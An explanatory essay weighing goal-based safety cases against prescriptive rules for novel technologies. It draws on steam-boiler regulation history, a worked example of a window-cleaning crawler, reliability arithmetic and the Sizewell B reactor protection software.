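# Whether goal-based safety arguments suit new technologies that have no established rules

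## What a goal-based safety argument is and how it differs from a rule

A goal-based safety argument is a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated safety goal by means the developer chose. A prescriptive rule instead fixes the means, which may be a design feature, a test or a procedure. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, illustrate the difference with a cliff. Under a rule, the owner must put a one-metre rail along the edge, while under a goal, the owner must keep people from falling over it.

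Under the rule, the owner only has to put up the rail, and an inspector can check it with a tape measure. An owner who is given the goal instead may build a wall, plant a thorn hedge or move the footpath inland. The owner then has to explain why the chosen measure will keep people from falling, and the inspector has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

Much regulation falls between the two. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes a long move away from rules about how to build, such as a rule that rivet holes must be drilled rather than punched. Next came guidelines that name the reviews a developer must carry out and the evidence to collect. One example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software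 safe. Under the latest approach, the developer also chooses the evidence and must justify that choice in a safety case, which is the documented argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. (Rushby's broader term, "assurance case", also covers other properties, such as security.) Penny and her co-authors, two of whom worked for Britain's aviation regulator, accept compliance with a standard as useful evidence in a safety case, but they expect a developer to add evidence about how the product itself behaves.

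### A small argument, step by step

A safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that the safety case is meant to establish. Evidence is what people have observed or measured, such as test results, analyses and records of use. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

Suppose no rule covers a new device, a twelve-kilogram crawler that clings to glass with suction pads and washes the windows of a six-storey hospital. Its maker begins by claiming that the crawler is acceptably safe for washing this hospital's windows while the pavement below stays open. Almost every phrase in that claim needs defining. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, does this for an insulin pump. He defines the pump by reference to a design document, "routine use" by reference to the user's guide, and "adequately safe" to mean that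 the maker has reduced every hazard as low as reasonably practicable, a British test that weighs a risk against the cost of reducing it. The crawler's maker would define its terms in the same way, and the resulting case would not cover a forty-storey tower in a high wind.

No single test could support so broad a claim, so the maker splits it into smaller claims, one for each way the crawler could hurt someone. The engineers find three: the crawler could fall, it could crack a pane and the glass could fall, or its power cable could give somebody a shock. The first claim is that the crawler will not fall on anyone, because the pads hold it to the glass, a safety line ties it to the roof, and either can carry the weight alone.

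Evidence supports the claims at this level. The maker has results from 200 trials of the pads on wet glass, and in every trial they held four times the crawler's weight. In a drop test, staff switched off the suction and the line caught the crawler. Penny and colleagues call this direct evidence because it bears on the claim itself. They also want backing evidence, which gives grounds for trusting the direct evidence. Here that might be the load gauge's calibration record and proof that the pads tested are the same model as those on the delivered crawler.

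Two hundred trials without a failure are too few to show that the pads fail less than once in ten thousand washes. Even if the pads failed once in every 67 attempts, a run of 200 would have no failures about one time in twenty. The maker must therefore rely on the safety line as well. Software testing has the same limit. According to Penny and colleagues, tests alone cannot convincingly show that software runs for more than about 100,000 hours, or eleven years, on average between failures. The draft requirements they describe for British air traffic software therefore call for a second, independent argument where the stakes are high.

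Someone has to judge whether the evidence is enough, but more trials would reduce that doubt. The step that depends most on judgement is higher in the argument, where the claims that the crawler will not fall, break glass or shock anyone are taken together to show that it is safe. That conclusion holds only if the crawler cannot hurt people in any other way, and no trial of the pads can show that. For example, the crawler might be parked across a window that firefighters need during a fire.

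Hawkins's pump has such a gap. Its hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, but experience with earlier pumps reveals another hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. Hawkins adds it to the log and adds a matching claim to the argument. He also asks for a separate argument about how the team compiled the log, and for a way for users to report hazards that nobody foresaw. These steps give reasons to think the list is complete but don't show that it is. The maker of the first crawler also can't learn of missing hazards from earlier crawlers, because there are none.

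A safety case is therefore what Rushby calls an inductive argument, meaning that the evidence strongly supports the claim without guaranteeing it. He notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure how strong that support is. He proposes confining the doubt to the bottom layer, where evidence supports claims, and making every step above it strictly logical. For the crawler, this would change "there is no fourth hazard" from an unstated assumption into a claim that needs its own evidence, so a reviewer could find the doubt that remains.

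### Where rules come from: steam boilers

Penny and colleagues describe prescriptive rules as a distillation of past experience. That distillation can take a long time, as it did for steam boilers.

According to the historian Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. After 1800, Richard Trevithick and other engineers exceeded 30. Many new owners did not understand their equipment, and it was not unusual for someone to raise the pressure by putting bricks on the safety valve. British records show two explosions in the first decade of the nineteenth century and 483 in the 1860s, which killed 710 people. The early counts are almost certainly too low, but the problem was plainly growing.

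It was hard to write a good rule while people disagreed about why boilers burst. A popular theory was that the water inside split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. The US government paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to investigate, and between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts how the team disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. The team also found that injecting water into a boiler full of hot steam lowered the pressure, although many had believed that doing so caused explosions.

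The U.S. Congress passed a weak inspection law for steamboats in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852. Under the later act, inspectors examined hulls and boilers, and a passenger steamboat got no papers until it complied. The act required a safety valve and a test of the boiler with water under pressure, which made it a fully prescriptive rule. Explosions fell from 0.0079 per million person-miles in 1852 to 0.0022 the year after. The rate had already dropped tenfold since 1825, so the later fall isn't clear evidence that the rule worked. Langlois and colleagues suspect that the government's research did more for safety than its regulation.

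The British figures need similar care. Rushby takes them from an assessment of Britain's boiler acts that appeared at the end of the century:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1866–75 | 561 | 636 |
| 1886–95 | 317 | 185 |

Deaths fell by more than two thirds, even though the top pressure in factory boilers had risen from 80 to 200 pounds per square inch in about fifteen years. Britain had no code of rules for factory boilers, so a code cannot explain the fall. Bartrip shows that the acts of 1882 and 1890 only set up inquiries after an explosion. They required no inspection or particular design, and deaths had begun to fall around 1870, before either act. Bartrip lists mild steel, drilled rivet holes, better-trained workers and private inspection among the possible causes, but does not choose among them.

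Another historian, Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, gives more of the credit to insurance companies, whose engineers visited a boiler up to five times a year. In the 1860s, about 2 in 10,000 British boilers inspected by insurers exploded each year, compared with about 6 in 10,000 of all British boilers. Selection may explain part of the gap. Bartrip reports that people at the time suspected the firms that paid for inspection were the careful ones anyway.

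France did things in the opposite order. Its government set rules for boilers in 1823, before one had exploded in the country, on the strength of accidents in Britain and America. In 1828 it issued a formula for the thickness of the walls:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

where t is the minimum thickness, d the boiler's diameter and n its highest working pressure in atmospheres. Fressoz believes this to be the first equation that fixed the legal shape of a technical object. So rules need not wait for accidents at home, if a government is willing to borrow other countries' accidents and trust its mathematicians with the rest. Whether the formula made boilers safer is another matter. France dropped it in 1865, and in the 1860s, with boilers built to the formula still at work, the French explosion rate was about the same as the British.

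Factory boilers in the United States went longest without rules. Without them, American boilers exploded at about four times the British or French rate between 1882 and 1892. On 10 March 1905, a boiler at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof. The explosion and fire killed 58 people and injured 117. According to *140 Years and Counting*, a short history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), Massachusetts then appointed a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, and the society formed its own committee in 1911. The Massachusetts rules set measurable limits. One of them, which ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* mentions, limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch.

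The society's first code, the 1914 edition, came out in 1915, more than a century after Trevithick's high-pressure engines, and ran to 114 small pages. By 2001, ASME reports, it had grown to more than 16,000 large pages, and 49 of the 50 states had written parts of it into law. Unlike a boiler maker today, the maker of the window crawler has no such experience to draw on.

### Three meanings of "no established rules"

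People say that a new technology has no established rules in three different situations, and the developer's argument has a different job in each.

Sometimes no rule exists. In 1860, for example, a British mill owner could install any boiler he liked, even in the basement of a full workshop or next to a school, and no inspector had the power to object. Without a rule to follow, a developer making a safety argument has to justify everything in it, starting with the list of hazards.

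Sometimes a rule exists but was written for a different design. The French formula was written for a large cylinder. After 1850 the engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water as it circulated through narrow tubes. The formula can still be used to calculate a thickness from a tube's diameter, but it doesn't cover how the tubes join or how the water moves through them. This happens often enough in aviation that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, has a procedure for writing a special condition, which is a requirement for one design with a novel feature that existing rules do not cover. Rushby cites one for the Boeing 787, on protecting the aircraft's data networks from unauthorised access. The developer can then rely on the old rules for most of the aircraft and argue only about the new part, provided everyone agrees where the new part ends.

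In the third situation, a rule exists and applies, and the developer can meet it, but nobody knows whether it works for the new system. French officials required a second safety valve, locked out of the workers' reach. An association of manufacturers in Mulhouse refused to apply the decree strictly, because nobody could check whether the disc of a locked valve had stuck. An inspector could confirm that the valve was locked without learning whether it worked. Rushby has a similar worry about aircraft software. When he wrote, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, though they had traced some to faulty requirements. That very good record comes from earlier systems and methods, and it is unclear how much of it carries over to aircraft that share functions with computers on the ground, or to software that adapts as it runs. A developer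 of such a system could meet all 71 objectives and still need to show the regulator why the system is safe.

Defenders of goal-based safety arguments say they let a regulator control a new technology before anyone has the experience to write rules for it. Critics reply that a new field has the weakest arguments and the reviewers least able to test them, especially when each argument is written for one system instead of built from a template that the whole field has reviewed.

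## The case for arguing before rules exist, and the objection from immaturity

Two British inquiries did much to turn regulators away from rules. Lord Robens reported on workplace safety law in 1972, and Lord Cullen reported in 1990 on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where an explosion had killed 167 people. Penny and colleagues take three complaints about rules from these reports. Rules draw on past experience, so in an inventive industry they can be unsuitable and sometimes create dangers. They also record the best practice from when they were written, and may stop a company from adopting better practice later. Finally, they shift responsibility from companies to regulators, because a company that has carried out every required step has done its legal duty. If an accident still happens, people blame the rule and the officials who wrote it.

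Penny and her co-authors conclude that the innovator is better placed than the regulator to make a design safe. The engineers who built the window crawler know how its pads lose suction and what happens next. An official would probably start from the rules for window-cleaning cradles, which might require a guard rail even though the crawler carries no worker. But those engineers also want the crawler approved, and much of the case against goal-based arguments starts from that conflict of interest.

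Aviation software is an example of guidelines becoming outdated. DO-178B came out in 1993, and the current version, DO-178C, replaced it only in 2011. In the meantime, Rushby recounts, developers had adopted new kinds of programming language and new ways of proving mathematically that code is correct. DO-178B allowed alternative methods if the developer could explain why they met the system's safety objectives. That was hard to do, because DO-178B did not explain why its own methods met them. Developers who used new methods under the guidelines therefore had to write a safety argument anyway, with no model to copy.

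The argument about oil platforms is similar. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and compared them with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record and does not use them. Peter Wilkinson, who had spent ten years regulating North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha, points out in a reply of the same title that a single organisation runs the submarines, which come in only a few classes. Offshore, many companies run everything from floating drilling rigs to steel platforms that stand on the seabed, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design. Wilkinson believes that rulemaking could never have kept up, but he doesn't want to abolish rules. Cullen recommended combining rules with goals, and Britain and Australia both do.

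Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010), software engineers at McMaster University in Canada, disagree. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, they reply that engineering codes are updated often, so rules need not become outdated. One Canadian standard requires the concrete in a thin shell to reach a strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days, which a laboratory can check objectively. The McMaster group accuses the defenders of safety cases of favouring creativity and progress over safety.

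Their reply works well for concrete. Maibaum and colleagues say engineers can write such codes because they have evidence and theory to base them on. They call this normal design, a term from the historian of engineering Walter Vincenti, and contrast it with radical design, in which some part of the established method is missing, perhaps because the technology is untried. The first window crawler is a radical design. It has no existing code to update, and nobody has the evidence to write one. The critics therefore need a separate objection for new technologies, that the immaturity that prevents good rules also prevents good arguments.

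### Thin evidence

In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) described a new goal-based standard for air traffic control that a long list of experts from both sides of the Atlantic had written and checked. Her project easily found important cases missing from the analysis behind the standard, and she thought the probabilities were invented, particularly those for human behaviour. She feared that regulators were setting goals before engineers had the methods to tell whether a design met them. She added that more review would not help if the methods were inadequate.

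Wilkinson answers that rules have the same problem. Anyone who writes a rule is in effect promising that people who follow it will be safe, and that promise needs evidence too. He is right, but years of use can provide that evidence for an old rule.

It is easy to calculate how much testing a claim needs. Suppose a device fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A maker who wants confidence C that the true failure rate is below p has to run enough trials to bring this chance down to 1 − C, because otherwise a worse device could too easily have passed by luck. Solving for n gives:

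n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The maker needs about 46,000 trials, not 200, to show with 99% confidence that the crawler's pads fail less than once in 10,000 washes. The table gives figures for other failure rates, assuming ten-minute trials run nonstop.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials (99% confidence) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 32 days |
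| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 320 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,515 | nearly 9 years |

If the maker decides in advance to allow for one failure, the number of trials needed rises from 46,000 to about 66,000. The trials also have to resemble real use, and the design has to stay the same throughout. Both conditions are hard to meet in a young field, where nobody yet knows which circumstances matter and engineers keep changing the design. If the maker switches to a softer rubber after 30,000 trials, somebody has to argue that the earlier results still apply.

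Rushby offers a partial way out. He writes the chance that software survives n flights without failing as:

P(no failure in n flights) = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

Here q is the confidence that the software has no faults, and f is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero while q stays the same. Analysis of the software supplies q, and flight experience supports the rest. Rushby finds that when q is above 0.9, the result stays well above q, even on the worst assumption about f, if the aircraft have already made more than a tenth of the n flights without a failure. So 1,000 test flights could support approval for 10,000 flights in total, and those could later support 100,000. He believes this explains how aircraft certification works in practice, since a new type begins with a small fleet and gathers experience as the fleet grows.

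A regulator of a new technology could likewise approve a few crawlers before approving thousands. But somebody has to start out more than 90% confident, before the first flight, that the software is free of faults, and that confidence comes from the developer's argument, which the critics distrust.

### SW01: writing novelty into a regulation

If a novel design comes with less evidence, a regulator could demand more. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority considered this when it drafted SW01, the air traffic software requirements that Penny and colleagues describe.

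SW01 sets four goals for the developer's evidence. The evidence must come from the version of the software the developer will deliver. It must show that the safety requirements are the right ones, that the software meets them, and that the developer can trace each of them through the design into the finished code without other functions interfering. The draft also has five assurance evidence levels, and the regulator expects a deeper and more rigorous argument at higher levels.

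The level depends mainly on how dangerous a failure would be. Penny and colleagues also wanted it to depend on what they call "shaping factors": how complex the requirements are, how novel the solution is, and how complicated the organisation behind it is. In their example, a project under stress, with a complex task, inexperienced contractors and a long chain of subcontracts, should get more scrutiny than one where an experienced contractor is building a small system much like its last.

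The draft of SW01 does not specify how much extra evidence a novel design needs, because no acceptable way to put this into the regulation was found. Scoring methods and decision graphs were tried, but none was suitable for a published rule. Instead, the organisation that runs the air traffic service proposes a level, and the regulator accepts or rejects it. The regulator can still ask for more evidence because a design is new, but the developer cannot look up how much more, and two developers with equally novel systems may get different answers. This gap is awkward for supporters of goal-based regulation, who recommend it because it suits innovation.

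### Hazards that nobody has listed

For a missing hazard, such as the crawler parked across a firefighter's window, the relevant number is the chance that the argument itself is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include it. They were writing about global catastrophes, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, but their formula applies to any argument that a harm is very unlikely:

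P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". A developer's safety case contains only the first of these probabilities, the chance of harm given that the argument is sound. Suppose the crawler's maker claims that the chance of the crawler killing someone in a year is one in ten million, or 10⁻⁷. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the yearly chance of a death is one in a thousand. Then:

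P(harm) = (10⁻⁷ × 0.99) + (10⁻³ × 0.01) ≈ 10⁻⁵

The risk is about a hundred times what the maker claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the maker does further analysis and lowers the claim to 10⁻⁹, the total risk hardly changes. If the field is so young that the chance of a flaw is 10%, the risk rises to about 10⁻⁴.

These inputs are guesses, as they would be in practice. To find a realistic figure, Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract scientific papers. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got the scrutiny that the top journals get. They treat this as a minimum for serious flaws, because an argument can be wrong without leading to a retraction. Safety cases differ from journal papers, but a 1% chance of a flaw in the first safety case for a new kind of machine doesn't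 look pessimistic.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than claimed. But when the claimed risk is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. For the same reason, the formula matters little for modest claims. Someone who puts a risk at 10% need not worry about an extra thousandth of a percentage point.

Ord and colleagues recommend a second, independent argument, which is also expected at SW01's higher levels. If the maker commissions one that also has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the two flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the risk falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, a fiftieth of what it was. In a new field, though, the two teams have probably read the same few papers and may overlook the same hazard. If half of each team's 1% comes from a hazard that neither team knows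 about, the risk falls only by half, to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Defenders reply that writing a safety case makes people look for hazards. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review of the British experience by the consultants Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve how organisations identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in a structured way. The review covered perceived benefits, so it is better evidence of what companies believed than of accidents they avoided.

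Leveson would make the search for hazards compulsory. She prefers a US defence standard, MIL-STD-882, which requires a hazard analysis and describes the results it must produce, but lets the developer choose the method so that the standard doesn't tie people to obsolete techniques. Similarly, SW01 expects developers to analyse the hazards of each design decision, including the choice of operating system, and to write a new safety requirement for any hazard they find that the software must guard against. Both sides would therefore accept a rule that developers must look for hazards, even where nobody can write a rule about what they must build.

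### Too few people to check

In 2014 Leveson compared how many people different countries employ to regulate offshore oil:

| Country | Inspectors or auditors | Installations |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | about 100 | 105 |
| United Kingdom | about one per rig | |
| United States | about 60 | 3,500 |

Each of the Norwegian inspectors has a master's degree or equivalent training, in subjects such as drilling or structural engineering. An American inspector oversees nearly 60 installations. Leveson, who had advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, concludes that the United States would never hire enough people to review safety cases properly, and that the system would decay until there was no adequate oversight. The figures don't show how large or complicated the installations are, so the true gap may be smaller than the ratio suggests, but it would have to be much smaller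 to undermine her conclusion.

A European regulator told Leveson that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail, so they accepted the applicants' probability calculations. When she asked how they could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

Under a shared code, inspectors get better with practice because each application looks much like the one before. Maibaum and colleagues argue that inspectors have little chance to build such expertise from safety cases when every developer chooses a different kind of evidence and line of argument, and that they cannot cope with hundreds of one-off cases. A new technology may bring only a handful of applications at first, which reduces the workload but gives inspectors even less to learn from. Mayo, Weaver and Kelly (2006), in *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases*,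 list the novelty of an argument and the experience of the people involved among the factors that affect a regulator's confidence, and note that regulators often leave these factors unstated.

Developers are short of experts too. According to Penny and colleagues, some British defence contractors still found it difficult to write a reasonable argument after several years of working under goal-based standards. A contractor may have to hire outside safety specialists, who may not know the industry's particular hazards or how the company made the product.

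Wilkinson's answer is to pay for a good regulator. He says that inspectors in Britain and Australia have had higher status and better salaries than their American counterparts, and that a rigorous challenge from them is an essential part of the system. This answers Leveson's objection for those two countries but not for one that won't spend the money, and she reports that some companies would like to take advantage of that. Several firms that promoted safety cases in the United States, most of them in industries with a poor safety culture, seemed to hope they could drop the hazard analysis that existing standards required and write whatever they liked. In Wilkinson's experience, however, North Sea operators found safety cases neither cheap nor easy, and had to take much more responsibility than before.

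Rushby supports safety cases but worries most about the shortage of reviewers. The committee that revised the aviation software guidelines deliberated for more than five years, but an argument written for a single system may have no readers except its developers and the officials who must approve it. He therefore wants most developers to adapt a template that the whole field has examined to their own system.

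Maibaum and colleagues concede that templates might help, but probably not enough. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report in *Safety Cases* that engineers have published very few accounts of reusing such templates (argument patterns), particularly between organisations. Penny and colleagues had earlier suggested teaching newcomers with real examples, but expected commercial secrecy to make these hard to find.

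Rushby's remedy also takes time, which is a weakness when the technology is new. A field can examine a template only once it has several developers and some experience to compare. The maker of the first crawler could borrow a template for the safety line, since climbers and window cleaners have used such lines for generations, but would still have to write an original argument for the pads. That argument is likely to have fewer outside readers than the rest, although it needs them most.

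### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. Leveson believes it has spoiled most of the safety cases she has seen. Someone trying to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and she thinks reviewers have the same weakness. The notorious example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing everyone on board. Rushby calls that safety case egregiously flawed, but he blames malpractice, because it did not disclose known hazards. Wilkinson complains that Leveson gives this one case too much weight.

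In the *NYTimes* discussion, Les Chambers (2014) asked her how rules would reduce the bias. He had written the safety case for a control system on an underground railway in Asia, and he agreed that bias was common. But he argued that, under any kind of regulation, a developer chooses which facts to show the regulator.

Chambers has a point, since a developer can also be selective about test results under a rule. But a clear rule leaves the inspector less to judge. An inspector who hopes that a cliff railing is high enough will still get the same reading from the tape measure. With a new technology, the bias may enter earlier, when a committee decides that one metre is enough.

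Few experiments have been done on the subject. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether the notation engineers use to set out an argument influences its structure. A common notation is the Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that begins with the claim that the system is safe and branches down to the evidence. Hobbs later cited his experiment as "some evidence" that using this notation leads to confirmation bias. However, an experiment on notation cannot show whether safety cases suffer from more bias than rules do.

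*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes safety cases at Hobbs's employer, BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system that it certifies for uses such as cars. Between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared six safety cases for the product, and all six satisfied outside auditors. For the 2018 certification, it instead asked engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, then tried to eliminate each of their doubts.

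This turned up more than twenty problems that everyone had missed. For example, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submitted a code change. They had always said yes when asked whether they followed this process. But when they were asked to think of any occasion when they had not, some said that they did not always publish new results after a reviewer sent the code back for changes. They had worried about this for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

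QNX had no control group, and it may have found some of the problems only because it was examining the same product for the seventh time. Still, six rounds of auditing had missed them, even though the product was established and had to meet established standards. Evidently, people can read safety cases too kindly even in a mature field.

Rushby recommends a similar exercise for reviewers, who would look for "defeaters", or reasons why a step in the argument might fail, much as an engineer looks for hazards in a design. Hawkins also puts better practice ahead of new notations. He thinks bias is likely when a company treats the safety case as paperwork and writes it after the fact. Any of this would improve the crawler's safety case, but asking engineers for their doubts is less useful for problems they haven't considered, and it may be that nobody at the company thought about firefighters.

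### Would rules written early do better?

Both calculations also count against early rules. Every rule rests on an argument, even if nobody wrote it down. Suppose a regulator had required four suction pads on every window crawler before anyone had built one. To claim that four pads fail less than once in 10,000 washes, the regulator would need the same 46,000 trials as the maker. A 1% chance that the regulator had overlooked a serious hazard would also raise the risk as much as the same chance that the maker had.

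Rules do have an advantage once several companies follow them. If fifty makers fit the same pads, they can divide the 46,050 trials and run 921 each, which they couldn't do if each used a different design. A rule that a committee writes for the whole industry may also attract more reviewers than one company's safety case, which should lower the chance of a flaw.

The drawback of a single early rule is that any flaw left in it affects the crawlers on every building. When makers write separate arguments, one maker's mistake affects only one kind of crawler, and the other makers can learn from the accident. A single rule may not raise the expected number of accidents, but it makes them more likely to happen together. Companies that want to use a better design may also have to wait for the committee to meet again.

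An early rule can do more good if it doesn't depend on knowing how the new technology fails. Suppose the regulator requires the hospital to close the pavement while the crawler works. If that cuts the chance of a death under a flawed argument from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, the total risk in the earlier example falls from about 10⁻⁵ to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A perfectly independent second argument would reduce the risk by the same amount, but with the rule nobody has to discover the missing hazard first. Maibaum and colleagues praise Canada's nuclear regulations for requiring separate systems for control and safety, which similarly protects people when the controls fail.

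Such a rule makes people walk around the closed pavement, and it can miss hazards such as the one to the patient behind the blocked window. The maker could also close the pavement voluntarily and say so in the safety case. But a maker who wants to sell crawlers has a reason to argue that the pavement can stay open, as this maker did. With a rule, the regulator can check that nobody is standing under a crawler, even if it cannot yet judge the pads.

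### What evidence could settle the dispute

Both sides appeal to accident records. Rushby notes that reportable accidents in Britain's offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the move to safety cases. Leveson's 2011 paper cites offshore oil as an industry that adopted safety cases and had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that the published North Sea figures do not support her claim. Leveson also argues that Britain's good workplace safety record predates safety cases by at least a century, and that industries with some of the best records, such as civil aviation, rely on rules.

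None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the safety case. Andrew Rae observed in an exchange with Leveson that governments often introduce safety cases as part of sweeping reforms, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference. Wilkinson admits this, and adds that major disasters are too rare to count reliably and that the more common injuries companies count are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

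In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) attribute each side's preference for goals or rules to a "worldview", or set of assumptions. They ask whether facts could favour one worldview over the other. They reach no definite conclusion, but they suggest how researchers might identify such facts.

Habli and colleagues, who specialize in safety cases, say the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They think researchers should ask whether and when safety cases do better than the alternatives. A controlled experiment is unlikely because no company will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. They propose instead that researchers write down rival explanations of how a safety case affects an engineering project, then observe real projects to see which explanation fits. For example, a safety case might lead engineers to understand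 their system better, or it might take money and attention from more useful safety work.

Knowing when people found the serious flaws in safety arguments would be especially useful for new technologies. Leveson's fears about review are too strong if reviewers usually find these flaws before the system goes into service. But if accidents usually reveal them, a developer's argument is a poor substitute for the experience that a new field lacks.

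## Sizewell B: a computer-based reactor protection system

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, is Britain's only pressurised water reactor. Construction began in 1988, and the station joined the grid in February 1995. Its main protection system runs on software, which was new for a British reactor. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate had to decide whether to trust that software when the standards for writing it were only a few years old.

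A protection system monitors a reactor and shuts it down when something goes wrong. The one at Sizewell B measures the neutrons in the core, the flow of cooling water and the water level in the steam generators, among other things (Wilson, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*). If a reading crosses its limit, the system drops control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. The fuel still gives off about 5% of its full heat after that, or some 174 megawatts (Ulbrich, *Verlässliche Systemsoftware*, a German university lecture, 2024). So the system also starts the pumps and opens the valves that keep the fuel cool.

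The computers form four channels, each with its own sensors, cables and power supply. Betts and Welbourne (1992) report in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* that any two channels can shut the reactor down. The system therefore still works if one channel fails while engineers are servicing another. A secondary protection system, which has hard-wired electronics and no software, provides backup. A minister told Parliament in June 1989 that the computers would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

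Software had advantages. Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, points out that conventional equipment fills many cabinets. It also uses rough approximations of quantities that a computer can calculate continuously, such as the heat each length of fuel is producing, so operators have to leave wider safety margins.

### The rules available

In 1986 the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 880, a standard for software in reactor safety systems. Welbourne, who had worked for one of the firms that later checked the Sizewell software, recalls that it was then the only document that set requirements for process computers with a safety role. The Ministry of Defence was still drafting its own standard, 00-55, in 1989. When an MP asked whether Sizewell B would have to meet it, the minister replied that the electricity board could decide, and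 that the inspectorate would consider the decision as part of the safety case.

So a rule applied to the system, but nobody could tell how much safety it would deliver. After the reactor had opened, an official study group also concluded, in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), that meeting the standards of the day would not by itself show that a system was fit for its purpose. Ministers had told Parliament in 1992 that comparison with international standards was "only one part" of the inspectorate's assessment (Hansard, 1992).

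The inspectorate also learned from regulators in the United States, Canada and France who had assessed similar systems and had been meeting its staff for several years. Canada's experience at the Darlington station near Toronto was a warning. Welbourne recounts that the regulators there decided to apply IEC 880 when the work was already well advanced, and the builders had to do a great deal of extra work to prove that their software was sound.

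Nuclear Electric, the company building Sizewell B in Britain, at least knew that it needed approval. Hansard (1990) records that the inspectorate would not allow fuel loading, then planned for December 1993, until inspectors had approved the safety case for the complete protection system.

### Why software defeats the usual calculation

Engineers usually work out the reliability of a system with spare channels from the failure rate of each channel. Suppose each of four channels fails in 1 emergency out of 1,000, and the failures are independent. Since any two channels can shut the reactor down, the system fails only if at least three channels fail together. With p as the chance that one channel fails:

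P(system fails) = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

Redundancy works for parts that fail at random. But the four channels at Sizewell B run identical software, so a programming mistake that disables one of them in some emergency will disable the others too. The spare channels then add nothing, and the chance of failure is back at 1 in 1,000. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, found that failures common to all the channels, rather than random failures, limited the reliability that Nuclear Electric could claim. The analysts had to assign a rate to these common failures.

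Testing is also less informative for software. Littlewood and colleagues note that a bridge that carries ten tonnes will normally carry nine, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that is almost the same. Repairs are risky as well. American engineers once made a change to telephone software that they thought too small to test, and it cut off long-distance calls on the eastern seaboard for several hours. The study group concluded that people must assume any program of reasonable size contains bugs.

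Engineers can speak of a protection system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it has to act, even though a program always responds to the same input in the same way. The study group reasons that nobody knows which inputs the next emergency will bring, or which of them would set off a hidden fault. However, engineers cannot calculate this probability from the system's parts.

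### Dividing the burden between two systems

Welbourne calculates in round numbers that the protection had to fail in fewer than 1 in 10 million emergencies (10⁻⁷). Regulators typically wanted releases of radioactivity to occur less than once in a million years, and some faults that require a shutdown can occur up to ten times a year. He says the lowest probability of failure that anyone can justify for a single system, however well made, is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵.

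Sizewell B therefore needed two systems. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the safety case required a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the computers and a stricter 10⁻⁴ for the hard-wired system, which used older technology. If the two fail independently, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁷.

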